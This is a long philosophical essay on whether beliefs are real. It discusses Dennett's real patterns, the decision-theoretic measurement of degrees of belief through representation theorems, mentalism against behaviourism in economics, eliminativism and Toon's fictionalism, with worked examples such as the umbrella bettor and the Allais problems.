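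These two processes leave different traces. The original program nearly always put the edges of bars at exactly 10, 20 and 30 dots from the side, while the other process more often put them at 9 or 11. By analogy, we could use evidence about the brain to find out whether Fodor is right about where the pattern comes from. Dennett argued that bar code is present in both sets of frames, and that it can make sense to keep using it even when we know which process produced it.

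Davidson looked for the pattern in what people say and do, and asked how an interpreter could discover it from scratch. Suppose she hears a stranger say "Es regnet" when it is raining, but not when it is dry. She can't tell what the sentence means without knowing what he believes, or the reverse. Davidson proposed that she assume the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. She can then take the sentence to mean that it is raining, and revise her guesses about his meanings and beliefs together as she hears more. Davidson called this radical interpretation, and held that what a speaker means and believes is what a fully informed interpreter could learn in this way.

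Richard Rorty, on Dennett's reading, thought that the pattern exists only in the eyes of those who see it. People who use folk psychology may seem to one another to succeed because they all play the same game and encourage each other. Dennett answered by comparing folk psychology with astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns in events. People have got rich by selling those patterns to others, he said, but never by betting on them. This is a good reply as long as we can check predictions without relying on folk psychology. We often can, since whether a man is at the airport at three o'clock doesn't depend on how anyone interprets him.

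Churchland agrees that the pattern is useful, but expects neuroscientists to find a much better one and abandon the concept of belief as a result. Dennett replies that a more accurate description might be too cumbersome to replace the simpler one.

### Two interpreters and one person

Davidson and Dennett both accepted W. V. Quine's claim that two schemes for translating a person's words can differ and still fit all the evidence. Davidson thought this harmless. We can give the air temperature as 0° Celsius or 32° Fahrenheit, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. Any prediction made on one scale can be converted to the other.

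Dennett thought interpretations of people could differ more seriously. He first imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the bar code pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, and uses a more complicated pattern that fails only 5 per cent of the time. Both patterns pass the test of compression. Brown says his is the real one, and Jones replies that his is much easier to use and is making him just as rich.

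Jones and Brown then interpret a woman called Ella. They agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires but not on every point, so they sometimes make different predictions. Suppose each predicts the answers to the same 100 yes-or-no questions about her. They agree on 86 and are right about 80 of those. They disagree on the other 14, and each is right about seven, so both score 87. If there were any pattern in who is right when they disagree, a third interpreter could learn when to trust each of them and might score up to 94. Dennett claims that there may be no such pattern, in which case neither man can improve his scheme by copying from the other.

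Dennett thinks there may be no fact that settles what Ella believes in the disputed cases, and that an observer may choose either interpretation on practical grounds. In his most dramatic example, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown is right, Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, just as Brown does when he is wrong about whether she will order steak or lobster. Dennett doesn't think every interpretation can be defended this way. We should reject one that has to explain her conduct by saying that she mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil.

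An obvious objection is that something in Ella's brain must have favoured Brown's account, at least in her last moments. Dennett agrees, but says that considering such details means leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. This reply assumes that beliefs are patterns one can see from the intentional stance. A realist who thinks they are inner states will treat the facts about Ella's brain as the best evidence of what she intended. Dennett's example therefore can't refute realism, but it shows how much his own view could leave unsettled. Jones and Brown agree about most of what Ella thinks, yet they may differ over the beliefs that matter most to her family or to a court.

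### Is compression too easy?

Many philosophers have since taken up the idea. *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (MIT Press, March 2026), edited by Millhouse, Petersen and Ross, collects work on the idea's use in physics, biology and economics and on whether large neural networks can understand anything.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that every pattern passes the test, because we can treat any set of data as the sum of any pattern we like and a remainder that we call noise. Scientists routinely do this. In measurements of sea height, oceanographers find a bulge that makes the surface about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. In the same data they find that the sea is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because gravity is uneven. They also find a difference of about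 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal, which they attribute to local factors such as tides, winds and currents.

Most arbitrary patterns would fail Dennett's test. If we compare frame A with the results of 900 coin tosses, about half the dots will differ, so describing the frame by listing the differences saves nothing. But McAllister argues that whether a pattern passes depends partly on what noise the data happen to contain. Suppose a cause produces a pattern that gives the shortest description of some data. We could leave that cause alone but change everything else that affects the measurements until a bogus pattern gave a shorter description. The test would then favour the bogus pattern. He thinks testing patterns by prediction does no better, because a pattern that fits new data badly is still present in them, with more noise, and any limit on how much noise to allow is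 arbitrary. He concludes that if any pattern is real, they all are.

McAllister's argument assumes that a real pattern must be evidence of a distinct cause. Dennett never required that, and his later frames contain bars that nothing in the process specified. If the new circumstances keep producing McAllister's bogus pattern, people can make money by betting on it, and Dennett has no reason to call it bogus. If they don't, predictions based on it will soon fail. Still, the objection adds to the doubts about inferring separate inner causes from the success of folk psychology.

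James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter test, which also requires that no other real pattern make the same predictions more efficiently. McAllister objects that this test allows at most one real pattern in any data set, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one. If he has read them correctly, Jones's and Brown's interpretations of Ella could not both describe real patterns.

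In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse refines the idea by asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can compute the interpretation. According to the Santa Fe Institute, he holds that the more complex the interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

The chess player in the Life world is really playing chess if a short key tells us which glider streams stand for which moves, and the same key works for the whole game. If we had to add an entry to the key for every move to make it come out legal, we would be supplying the chess ourselves. Millhouse's criterion applies to the system itself as well as to the data that a model predicts, so it sets a stricter standard for believers than Dennett's does. We might also use it to choose between Jones's and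 Brown's ascriptions, if one man's were much easier to match with Ella's physical states. But it doesn't require those states to be sentences in the head, and it allows a pattern to be present to a greater or lesser degree.

### Patterns and observers

Some people notice patterns that others miss. Dennett mentions that expert chess players remember positions from real games very well but are much worse with pieces placed at random, while beginners find both equally hard. He accepts that the notion of a pattern has a "loose but unbreakable link to observers", and critics may suspect that this makes beliefs depend on observers too.

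Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, separates two questions. How well a given description compresses the data is a matter of mathematics. Which description we should use depends partly on how much detail we need and how much calculation we can manage. He adds up the length of a model and the cost of correcting its errors, and illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110:

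- repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits to state and gets 10 digits wrong, for a total of 12;
- repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and gets 2 digits wrong, for a total of 10;
- copying out the string takes 16 bits and has no errors.

The middle model has the shortest total description of the three. To keep the example simple, Gładziejewski counts one bit for each error and leaves out the bits needed to record its location. A better model, which he doesn't list, is to write "01101110" twice. This takes 8 bits and makes no errors. It was the best of the four even before anyone thought of it, so its advantage doesn't depend on an observer.

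Gładziejewski also thinks brains work this way. On the theory he favours, the brain predicts its sensory input and revises its model of the world to reduce its errors, which amounts to finding a short description of the input. Doors, tigers and selves are then real patterns in what reaches our senses. He accepts that they would be equally real for a brain in a vat if a computer fed it the same signals.

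This is a rather weak form of realism about belief. The brain in the vat would seem to see its neighbour take an umbrella, and could predict her behaviour by ascribing to her a belief about rain. The pattern in its sensory input would be as real as the one in ours, even if the computer produced only images and there were no neighbour to believe anything. Belief therefore requires a pattern in the conduct of an actual creature or machine, not just in the evidence available to an observer.

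### Beliefs, fluids and the label "instrumentalism"

The strongest argument against treating beliefs as mere instruments comes from physics. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) considers a sealed box of water a few centimetres across. Physicists can describe the water as about 10²⁴ atoms or molecules, giving three numbers for the position of each and three for its velocity. They can also describe it as a continuous fluid, using a few smooth functions for quantities such as density and temperature. Fluids don't appear in the theory of atoms, so an instrumentalist might say that only the atoms are real and "fluid" is a convenient fiction.

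Wallace points out that this reasoning also applies to atoms, which are not fundamental either. Physicists describe them with deeper theories, and regard even the deepest well-tested theory as an approximation to something still unknown. Anyone who applied the reasoning consistently would have to call every entity in every confirmed theory a fiction. Wallace prefers to say that fluids are real patterns in the behaviour of atoms, because theories that include fluids explain and predict so much. He says the same of beliefs, which he thinks exist at the scales where we use the intentional stance.

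Wallace partly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Physicists can derive the equations for fluids from the physics of atoms, and in many cases their calculations match measurements, but nobody has derived folk psychology from neuroscience. Wallace assumes that mechanisms in the brain explain why the intentional stance works, and he presents his conclusion about the mind as tentative. His argument does show that absence from a more basic description does not by itself make beliefs unreal.

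Dennett declined to call his view either realism or instrumentalism, because he thought the view was clearer than either label. It still fits the definition of instrumentalism about beliefs, because it allows an ascription to be correct without a separate inner state to match it. It is soft instrumentalism, and whether an ascription succeeds depends on facts about the believer that an interpreter can get wrong.

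Mölder defends a form of interpretivism in *Mind Re-ascribed* (2018) but denies that it is instrumentalism. He borrows Dennett's comparison between belief and dust. Scientists discovered what water is made of, but they couldn't discover that dust was really something else, because there is nothing more to being dust than what we already know. Mölder thinks beliefs have no hidden nature either, and that a person has a belief in the undemanding sense that an ascription of it is true of her.

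However, Mölder attributes the success of belief explanations to lower-level causes, whereas Dennett insists that a predictive pattern is itself a causal power. Dennett's example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters. This is good evidence that what people believe affects what they do. But a realist can accept all of it and add that the sign draws people in by changing something inside each of them.

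## Degrees of belief and utilities computed from choices

Dennett compared beliefs with centres of gravity, but the interpreters he describes have no formula for working out what someone believes. If a person's choices meet certain conditions, however, decision theorists can calculate from those choices alone how strongly she believes that it will rain and how much she wants to stay dry. If any beliefs and desires exist only as the results of a calculation, these should be the clearest examples.

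In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) regard decision theory as a more scientific version of folk psychology. In their example, Franz goes to Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that he can get it there but not in his office. An economist replaces his desires with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and his beliefs with a probability function, which gives each possible state of the world a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the economist counts an act as rational if no other act has a higher expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

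### Measuring a belief with an urn

Suppose the woman with the umbrella gives a utility of 1 to staying dry with her hands free, 0 to getting soaked, and 0.8 to carrying an umbrella, whether or not it rains. If her degree of belief in rain is 0.7, the expected utilities are:

taking the umbrella: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.8

leaving it at home: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

So she takes the umbrella. But with these utilities she would take it at any degree of belief in rain above 0.2, and if she hated carrying umbrellas she might take it only if she were almost certain of rain. Her neighbour can't work out both her belief and her desire from this one choice.

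He can separate them by offering her bets. He shows her an urn of 100 balls, some of them red, and lets her choose between £10 if it rains and £10 if she draws a red ball. With 60 red balls she prefers to bet on rain, with 80 she prefers the urn, and with 70 she doesn't mind which she gets. Writing P for her degree of belief in rain and u for utility, her indifference means that:

P × u(£10) + (1 − P) × u(£0) = 0.7 × u(£10) + 0.3 × u(£0)

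If we subtract u(£0) from both sides and divide by u(£10) − u(£0), we get P = 0.7. We don't need to know how much she wants £10, because the same prize appears on both sides.

The neighbour can measure utilities in a similar way. Suppose she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and taking a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of staying dry with her hands free and a 20 per cent chance of getting soaked. If staying dry with her hands free has a utility of 1 and getting soaked has a utility of 0, then carrying the umbrella has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

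### What Ramsey and Savage proved

The urn method assumes that the woman accepts the stated chances. In a paper written in 1926, Frank Ramsey showed how to do without them. He began by looking for a proposition that she doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a certain coin landed heads. Suppose she prefers one prize to another, but doesn't mind whether she gets the better prize on heads and the worse on tails or the other way round. Then her degree of belief in heads is one half. One can then use her choices between bets on the coin to find which outcome lies halfway between two others in utility, and build up a scale by repeating the process. With that scale, one can measure her other degrees of belief.

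Leonard Savage published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954. He described an act by the outcome it would have in each possible state of the world, and laid down conditions, or axioms, for a person's preferences among acts. The main ones, in words, are:

- she can compare any two acts, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C;
- if two acts have the same outcome in some states, her preference between them depends only on the other states;
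- if she prefers one outcome to another, she prefers it whichever state turns out to be the actual one;
- if she would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, she would do so whatever the prize;
- she is not indifferent between all acts;
- if she prefers one act to another, she still does so after a change in the outcome of either in a sufficiently unlikely event.

Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy his axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Philosophers call this a representation theorem because it shows that one can represent her preferences in this way. The probability function is unique, and so is the utility function except for its zero and its unit, which are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

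The proof of the theorem assumes nothing about what goes on inside the person. Economists also apply the theory to firms and animals, and researchers have fitted utilities to the choices of language models. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* attributes some of the confusion about Ramsey's work to a failure to distinguish the problem of measuring degrees of belief from the problem of justifying claims about what rational beliefs are like. To measure something, one usually assumes that it exists, and Savage's proof doesn't establish that degrees of belief exist.

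### When money is worth more in the rain

Savage's probability function is unique only if the utility of each outcome is the same in every state. But £10 may be worth more to someone in the rain, when she needs a taxi, than on a dry day when she can walk.

Suppose a woman's preferences among bets on the weather depend only on the sum of what she would get if it rained and what she would get if it stayed dry. One economist says that she gives rain and dry weather a probability of 1/2 each, and that a pound has a utility of 1 in either case. Another says that she gives rain a probability of 1/3 and dry weather 2/3, but that a pound has a utility of 2 when it rains and 1 when it is dry.

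| Bet | Expected utility with (1/2, 1/2) | Expected utility with (1/3, 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| £12 if it rains | 1/2 × 12 = 6 | 1/3 × 24 = 8 |
| £10 if it stays dry | 1/2 × 10 = 5 | 2/3 × 10 = 6.67 |
| £4 either way | 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 4 = 4 | 1/3 × 8 + 2/3 × 4 = 5.33 |

The right-hand figure is always 4/3 of the left-hand one, so the economists will agree about every choice she makes. Both descriptions also satisfy the axiom about outcomes, since she prefers more money to less in either kind of weather. Savage's theorem requires far more than two states, but the same adjustment works with any number. One can change a state's probability, as long as it doesn't become zero, and compensate by changing the utilities in that state in the opposite direction.

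The urn doesn't help to decide between the economists. On the second economist's description, a bet that pays £10 if it rains has an expected utility of 1/3 × 20 = 6.67. A bet on red from an urn with 50 red balls gives her an even chance of £10. That £10 is worth 20 if it rains and 10 if it is dry, so the bet's expected utility is 1/2 × (1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × 10) = 6.67. She will be indifferent between the two bets when half the balls are red, and the neighbour will conclude that her degree of belief in rain is 1/2, even if it is really 1/3.

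Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems can't correctly represent people whose utilities vary in this way, and that we are arguably such people. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, gave axioms that allow utilities to depend on events, and found that the probabilities are then not unique. They also proposed an economic reason for selecting one set of probabilities. An instrumentalist may be content with that, since any set that fits will predict the woman's bets, but a realist wants to know which set, if any, describes her opinion of the weather. We could ask her, or find out whether she takes taxis in the rain, but then we would be relying on more than her bets.

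### Beliefs that break the laws of probability

The two economists at least agree that her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and that she maximises expected utility. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences like hers also fit degrees of belief that don't obey those laws, if we don't assume that people maximise expected utility.

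For example, if we multiply each of the probabilities of the woman with the umbrella by 9 and add 1, her degree of belief in rain becomes 7.3 and in dry weather 3.7. An impossibility now gets 1 and a certainty gets 10. These numbers are too big to be probabilities, and they also don't add up the way probabilities do. It is certain that it will either rain or stay dry, so "rain or dry" gets 10, but 7.3 and 3.7 add up to 11.

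We can still predict her choices with these numbers if we change the rule for valuing acts. Before multiplying by a utility, we subtract 1 from the degree of belief:

taking the umbrella: 6.3 × 0.8 + 2.7 × 0.8 = 7.2

leaving it at home: 6.3 × 0 + 2.7 × 1 = 2.7

Each value is nine times the corresponding expected utility, so the ranking of acts will never change.

This seems to be only a change of scale. Meacham and Weisberg also give a less regular example, in which a probability p below 1 becomes 1/(1 − p) − 2. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 then become 0, 1.33 and 8. The order stays the same, but the two equal steps become very unequal, and any probability below one half becomes a negative number. With a suitable rule for valuing acts, this function fits the same choices too.

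As Meacham and Weisberg present his view, Zynda accepts the consequence. He holds that the only real features of a person's beliefs are those that all the representations share. On this view, she really does think rain is more likely than dry weather, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it is.

Meacham and Weisberg think that this leaves out too much. In their example, you would decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might need to think about whether to stake it on Bush or on Dick Cheney being one. This is presumably in part because the gap between your degrees of belief is huge in the first case and tiny in the second. Zynda's view also makes it impossible to say that one person is more confident of something than another is.

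These are good reasons to think the size of the gap is real, but they include evidence that the theorems leave out, such as how long someone takes to choose. Zynda's position also has a difficulty once we allow utilities to vary with the state. In one economist's representation, the woman thinks rain is just as likely as dry weather, while in the other's she thinks it is less likely. The two representations don't rank rain and dry weather the same way, so if only shared features are real, very little of her belief about the weather is real.

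*Realism and representations in decision theory* presents this as a problem for realists, who need an account of when two representations describe the same thing in different ways. Without one, it is unclear what they mean by saying that someone has a degree of belief of 0.7. An instrumentalist can predict bets without such an account, but needs one to say what anyone believes.

### Being representable and being so

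Even a unique representation might be false of the person. Meacham and Weisberg point out that one could represent a bank's cash machine as a human teller who never tires, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences among acts as they were. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how, yet he goes on choosing whatever will keep her safe. Savage's theorem would still assign him the probabilities and utilities he had before the blow.

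Many instrumentalists would deny that this could happen. If Holmes reliably does what will keep Adler safe, they would ask what makes it true that he wants her in danger. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this objection and answer that it adds an assumption that is not part of any theorem. The assumption, which they call Representation Accuracy, is that if someone's preferences have a unique representation of this kind, then it describes her actual degrees of belief and utilities. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise holds that the theorems give no reason to think that a probability function built from preferences must match a person's degrees of belief.

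One could defend a link of this kind as an empirical claim about people, but people often don't satisfy the axioms. In a well-known experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) adapted a pair of problems from the economist Maurice Allais. Subjects first chose between

- 2,400 for certain, and
- a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

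Most took the certain 2,400. They also chose between a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, and here most took the chance of 2,500. If u(0) = 0, the preference for the certain sum means that u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400). Taking 0.66 × u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500)

But the preference in the other problem implies the reverse. If someone accepts the stated chances and makes both choices, there is no utility function on which both choices maximise her expected utility.

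A defender can say that people satisfy the axioms approximately. Meacham and Weisberg answer that other theories, such as a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory, are just as abstract and fit people's choices better, though they acknowledge that this is still disputed. An instrumentalist could adopt whichever theory predicts best, consistent with Dennett's test for real patterns. But since the theories use different rules, they may assign different degrees of belief and utilities to the same person, and the instrumentalist would have to accept that what that person believes depends on the choice of theory.

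We could also make the link true by definition, so that "degree of belief" just means the number the theorem provides. Then someone whose choices in Allais's problems violate the theorem's axioms has no degrees of belief, and the term no longer applies to the people we wanted to understand. We might save the theory by adjusting people's utilities. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. Perhaps they enjoy a saving more when it is a large part of the price. But Meacham and Weisberg argue that if we count every bias and impulse as a desire, utility is just whatever remains of a preference after we subtract belief, and the claim that people maximise it is trivial.

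In *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) raise a different objection to the link between choices and degrees of belief. They imagine a Zen monk who has opinions about what will happen but no preferences. He prefers no bet to any other, so no pattern of choices could determine his degrees of belief, yet he seems to have them. Savage's axioms exclude him because he is indifferent between all acts. Eriksson and Hájek suggest treating degree of belief as a basic concept, understood through its place in our theories, rather than defining it by bets.

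The monk is a good counterexample to the view that a degree of belief is only a disposition to bet. He is less of a problem for Dennett, who would also consider what the monk has seen and what he says when asked about the weather. However, an interpreter who relies on this further evidence can no longer claim that the degrees of belief they assign are as exact as those in Savage's theorem.

### Mentalism and behaviourism in economics

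Economists have also debated this. Those in the revealed preference tradition, which Paul Samuelson helped to found, study preferences through people's choices. Dietrich and List define behaviourism as the view that the beliefs and preferences in economic theories are only constructs that redescribe behaviour, and mentalism as the view that they are real phenomena, like electrons. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms from psychology, behaviourists treat utility as an intervening variable and mentalists treat it as a hypothetical construct.

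Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict behaviourism in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). Dietrich and List read them as holding that economists should test their theories only against people's choices, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On this view, the economists who gave our bettor probabilities of (1/2, 1/2) and (1/3, 2/3) do not disagree.

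Dietrich and List reply that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up broken pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. The evidence available to a science also changes. Physicists have found ways to detect particles that once seemed purely theoretical, and economists could use not only people's choices but also what they say, or measurements of their bodies and brains. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi already treated people's expressions of satisfaction, along with their choices, as signs of their utilities.

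Dietrich and List conclude that economists can keep the revealed preference method, which treats choices as evidence of preferences, without holding that preferences consist of choices. They agree with Gul and Pesendorfer on one point, that economics should not turn into neuroscience. Dietrich and List hold that the mind belongs to a higher level of description than the brain, and that a mentalist can explain Franz's trip to Starbucks by his beliefs and preferences without mentioning neurons.

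Their argument is convincing against anyone who thinks that a mind consists only of choices, but it gives less support to realism about beliefs as inner causes. Dennett could accept that preferences are real and that economists should consider more than choices, and still hold that no separate inner state need match each number. Further evidence could come from the bettor. Suppose that a new forecast changes both her bets and what she says about the chance of rain, whereas a cut in taxi fares changes her bets but not what she says about rain. That would be some reason to think that her degree of belief and her utilities depend on different things inside her, and that the economist who separates them is doing more than summarising her choices.

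## Eliminativism, fictionalism and dispositionalism

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) argued that folk psychology is a theory and quite probably a false one, and that beliefs and desires may turn out not to exist. He expected neuroscientists to replace folk psychology, whereas economists who assign people probabilities and utilities are refining it.

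### Churchland's case against folk psychology

Churchland first tried to show that folk psychology has the form of a scientific theory. In physics, anything of mass m subject to a net force f accelerates at f/m. In folk psychology, anyone who believes that p, and believes that if p then q, also believes that q, barring confusion or distraction. Any numbers can replace m and f, and any propositions can replace p and q. Logic relates the beliefs as arithmetic relates the physical quantities. If the analogy holds, folk psychology can be false in the same way as a physical theory.

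Churchland then pointed to how much folk psychology leaves unexplained. Nobody can use beliefs and desires to explain why we sleep, what mental illness is, how a fielder runs to catch a ball, or how the brain gets a scene with depth from two flat images. Learning is especially difficult to explain, because folk psychologists think of it as acquiring and storing beliefs, but infants have to learn how to acquire and store beliefs in the first place. Churchland conceded that such gaps don't show that folk psychology is false. A defender can add that a neighbour who explains why a woman took an umbrella isn't trying to explain how she saw it.

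Churchland also complained that folk psychology has hardly changed in 25 centuries, except that people apply it to fewer things. They once thought that the wind could be angry and the moon jealous. Now they ascribe such states only to one another and the higher animals, and they are scarcely better at it than Sophocles was. This complaint overlooks some progress, since Ramsey and Savage turned beliefs and desires into measurable quantities, at least in favourable cases. Churchland could answer that real people violate Savage's axioms, and that people still predict one another's everyday behaviour much as the ancient Greeks did.

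He thought folk psychology's worst failing was its poor fit with other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience increasingly form one account of human beings, and beliefs have no place in it. A common reply is that beliefs belong to a more abstract level of description, so we shouldn't expect to find them among neurons.

Churchland answered with a story about alchemy. Alchemists held that metals shine and melt because of a spirit they called mercury. Faced with modern chemistry, they could have redefined "ensouled by mercury" as any state that disposes a thing to reflect light, melt when heated and combine with other things in that state. They could then have said that chemists, who study particles, were working at the wrong level to refute them. This defence sounds reasonable even though alchemy was a terrible theory.

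The story shows that calling beliefs abstract doesn't protect them from refutation, but not that beliefs are as bad a posit as the alchemists' spirits. Churchland himself says that the alchemists got what control they had mainly from the craft they learned as apprentices, and that their theory added little. By contrast, when a stranger phones to say he will be on the 3 p.m. flight, it is hard to see how you would get to the airport at the right time without a view about what he intends.

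Churchland answers no to all three questions about the umbrella. Something in the woman's brain caused her to take it, but it doesn't divide into a belief and a desire. He imagined a future in which scientists describe brain states as solids in four or five dimensions, and a sentence such as "It's going to rain" is a one-dimensional projection of one. The sentence carries some information about her state but omits most of it. He presented this as speculation and claimed only that folk psychology was "a serious candidate for outright elimination". William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon later gave a separate argument based on neural networks.

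### Does eliminativism refute itself?

Many philosophers have thought that nobody can coherently assert Churchland's view:

1. A statement is meaningful only if it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate.
2. If eliminativism is true, nobody has beliefs or intentions.
3. So if eliminativism is true, the statement of it is meaningless, and a meaningless statement can't be true.

Churchland replied that the first premise presupposes folk psychology, which is what is in dispute. He borrowed a parallel from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differed from dead ones by having a vital spirit. One of them might have argued that anyone who denies that vital spirit exists has none by his own account, so he must be dead and can't say anything meaningful. The argument fails because being alive doesn't require a vital spirit, and perhaps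 asserting something doesn't require a belief either.

This reply rebuts the charge of contradiction. But biologists eventually explained what being alive consists in, and eliminativists have no comparable account of assertion. We ordinarily distinguish a lie from an honest mistake by what the speaker believed, so an eliminativist needs another way to draw that distinction or a reason to give it up.

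### From a false theory to no beliefs

Stich, who had helped to make the case for eliminativism, came to think that its conclusion was less clear than it seemed. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, separate four claims that eliminativists usually make:

- "belief" and "desire" are terms of a common-sense theory;
- that theory is seriously mistaken;
- a mature science of the mind will not mention beliefs and desires;
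- beliefs and desires do not exist.

They remark that people on both sides often seem to infer the last claim from one of the others but seldom argue for the inference, which does need an argument. The ancients wrongly thought that the stars were fixed to a sphere that turned once a day, but we don't conclude that there are no stars. Chemists were also wrong about phlogiston, and in that case we do conclude that it doesn't exist. On Lewis's account, beliefs exist if something in us comes close enough to fitting the platitudes about them, but he left it vague how close it has to come. If "belief" instead works as "water" does, and refers to whatever people have been talking about all along, beliefs might exist even if most of the platitudes are false. Two people could therefore agree about everything in the brain and disagree about whether there are beliefs, because they disagree about how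 words refer.

Stich and Ravenscroft's main doubt concerns the term "folk psychology", which may mean either the theory implicit in what people say about minds or whatever is stored in their heads that enables them to predict one another. What is stored might not consist of statements. Someone who can tie her shoes may be relying on stored instructions, such as "take the left end in the left hand", which are neither true nor false. If the neighbour predicts the woman's behaviour by following stored instructions, those instructions contain no false claims for an eliminativist to expose.

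### Beliefs that exist but are not a natural kind

Posłajko's view in *Unreal Beliefs*, which he calls minimal non-realism, is roughly that beliefs exist but a mature science might have no use for them. Zawidzki explains that Posłajko tests the category of belief against two accounts of natural kinds. On Richard Boyd's account, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, as natural selection does for the features of a species. Muhammad Ali Khalidi's account requires only that the category support robust and surprising generalisations. Posłajko finds too little evidence that belief passes either test, because cognitive psychologists use the word "belief" for several different things and don't agree on how to detect beliefs.

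Since Posłajko accepts that beliefs exist, he can allow that the neighbour's ascriptions are true. But he sees little evidence that they describe the woman's inner organisation, so he would probably deny that they correspond to separate inner states. He also doubts that beliefs, classified by their content, cause behaviour. It seems that the state that moves an arm could be the same even if we ascribed a different content, as with the two women on Earth and Twin Earth.

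Zawidzki replies that confusion among psychologists doesn't show that ordinary people fail to make good predictions when they ascribe beliefs. Posłajko answers that even if people coordinate very well, this may not be because they use a theory about beliefs. Zawidzki agrees that it often isn't, but thinks long-term planning frequently depends on keeping track of what others know and don't know.

He also suggests two mechanisms that could satisfy Boyd. Following Dennett, he proposes that natural selection produces well-designed creatures, whose behaviour we can interpret by ascribing beliefs. The second mechanism comes from Robert Brandom, who thinks ascribing a belief to someone means holding her to certain commitments. A woman who says Cleveland is north of Columbus has committed herself to Columbus being south of Cleveland. People correct anyone who accepts one claim and denies the other,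 so the two reliably go together.

Brandom's idea also fits the odd fact that we can hold people to the beliefs we ascribe to them. If a man says that his team will lose and then bets on it to win, we needn't stop ascribing to him the belief that it will lose. We can ask him to explain himself or to change his bet. By contrast, if someone guesses from her symptoms that she has COVID and then tests negative, she can only question her guess or the test.

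Neither mechanism covers every case. Natural selection may explain why a mouse avoids cats, but it is a poor explanation of why people's opinions about two cities in Ohio fit together. Social pressure explains that better, but it can't explain the mouse's behavior, since nobody holds mice to commitments. Zawidzki may therefore have found mechanisms for two kinds of belief rather than one, which is close to what Posłajko suspected. Zawidzki admits that both proposals revise the everyday concept. He thinks any scientific account would have to, including Fodor's, since most people don't think of their beliefs as computational states.

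### Toon's fictionalism

Adam Toon defends fictionalism in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). He thinks that we speak as if people had sentences or notebooks inside them, and that in doing so we say something true about their conduct. In *Fictionalism and the folk*, he bases this view on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. For example, someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, and in doing so tells you where the town really is.

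Suppose someone says, "Tom believes the train to Exeter departs at 12.03". Toon, in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, holds that the speaker is pretending that Tom has an inner notebook with the time of the train in it. On this view, the speaker asserts that Tom's conduct makes this pretence appropriate. Tom hurries to the platform at 12.02, for example, and says "12.03" if asked about the train. If he strolled to the waiting room instead, the assertion would be false.

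Behaviourists would try to state these facts about Tom without the notebook. Toon thinks they fail because some metaphors have no literal paraphrase. A man who wants to go to Madrid may run for a plane, take a ferry to Santander if he is afraid of flying, or leaf sadly through brochures if he can't afford the trip. We may be unable to say what these actions have in common, except that each makes it appropriate to pretend that he has a certain inner state. Similarly, we may be unable to say what all angry clouds have in common, except that it is natural to call them angry.

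Toon separates what the neighbour's words mean from what the neighbour uses them to assert. Taken literally, the words describe inner representations that the woman doesn't have, but what he asserts about her conduct can be true even if no separate inner state corresponds to each ascription. Toon discusses causes using the sentence "The angry clouds caused Ruth to fetch her umbrella". It can be a good explanation even though clouds are never angry, because whatever state of the clouds makes the metaphor appropriate also caused Ruth to fetch the umbrella. Similarly, some state of the woman can have caused her to take her umbrella without being a separate belief.

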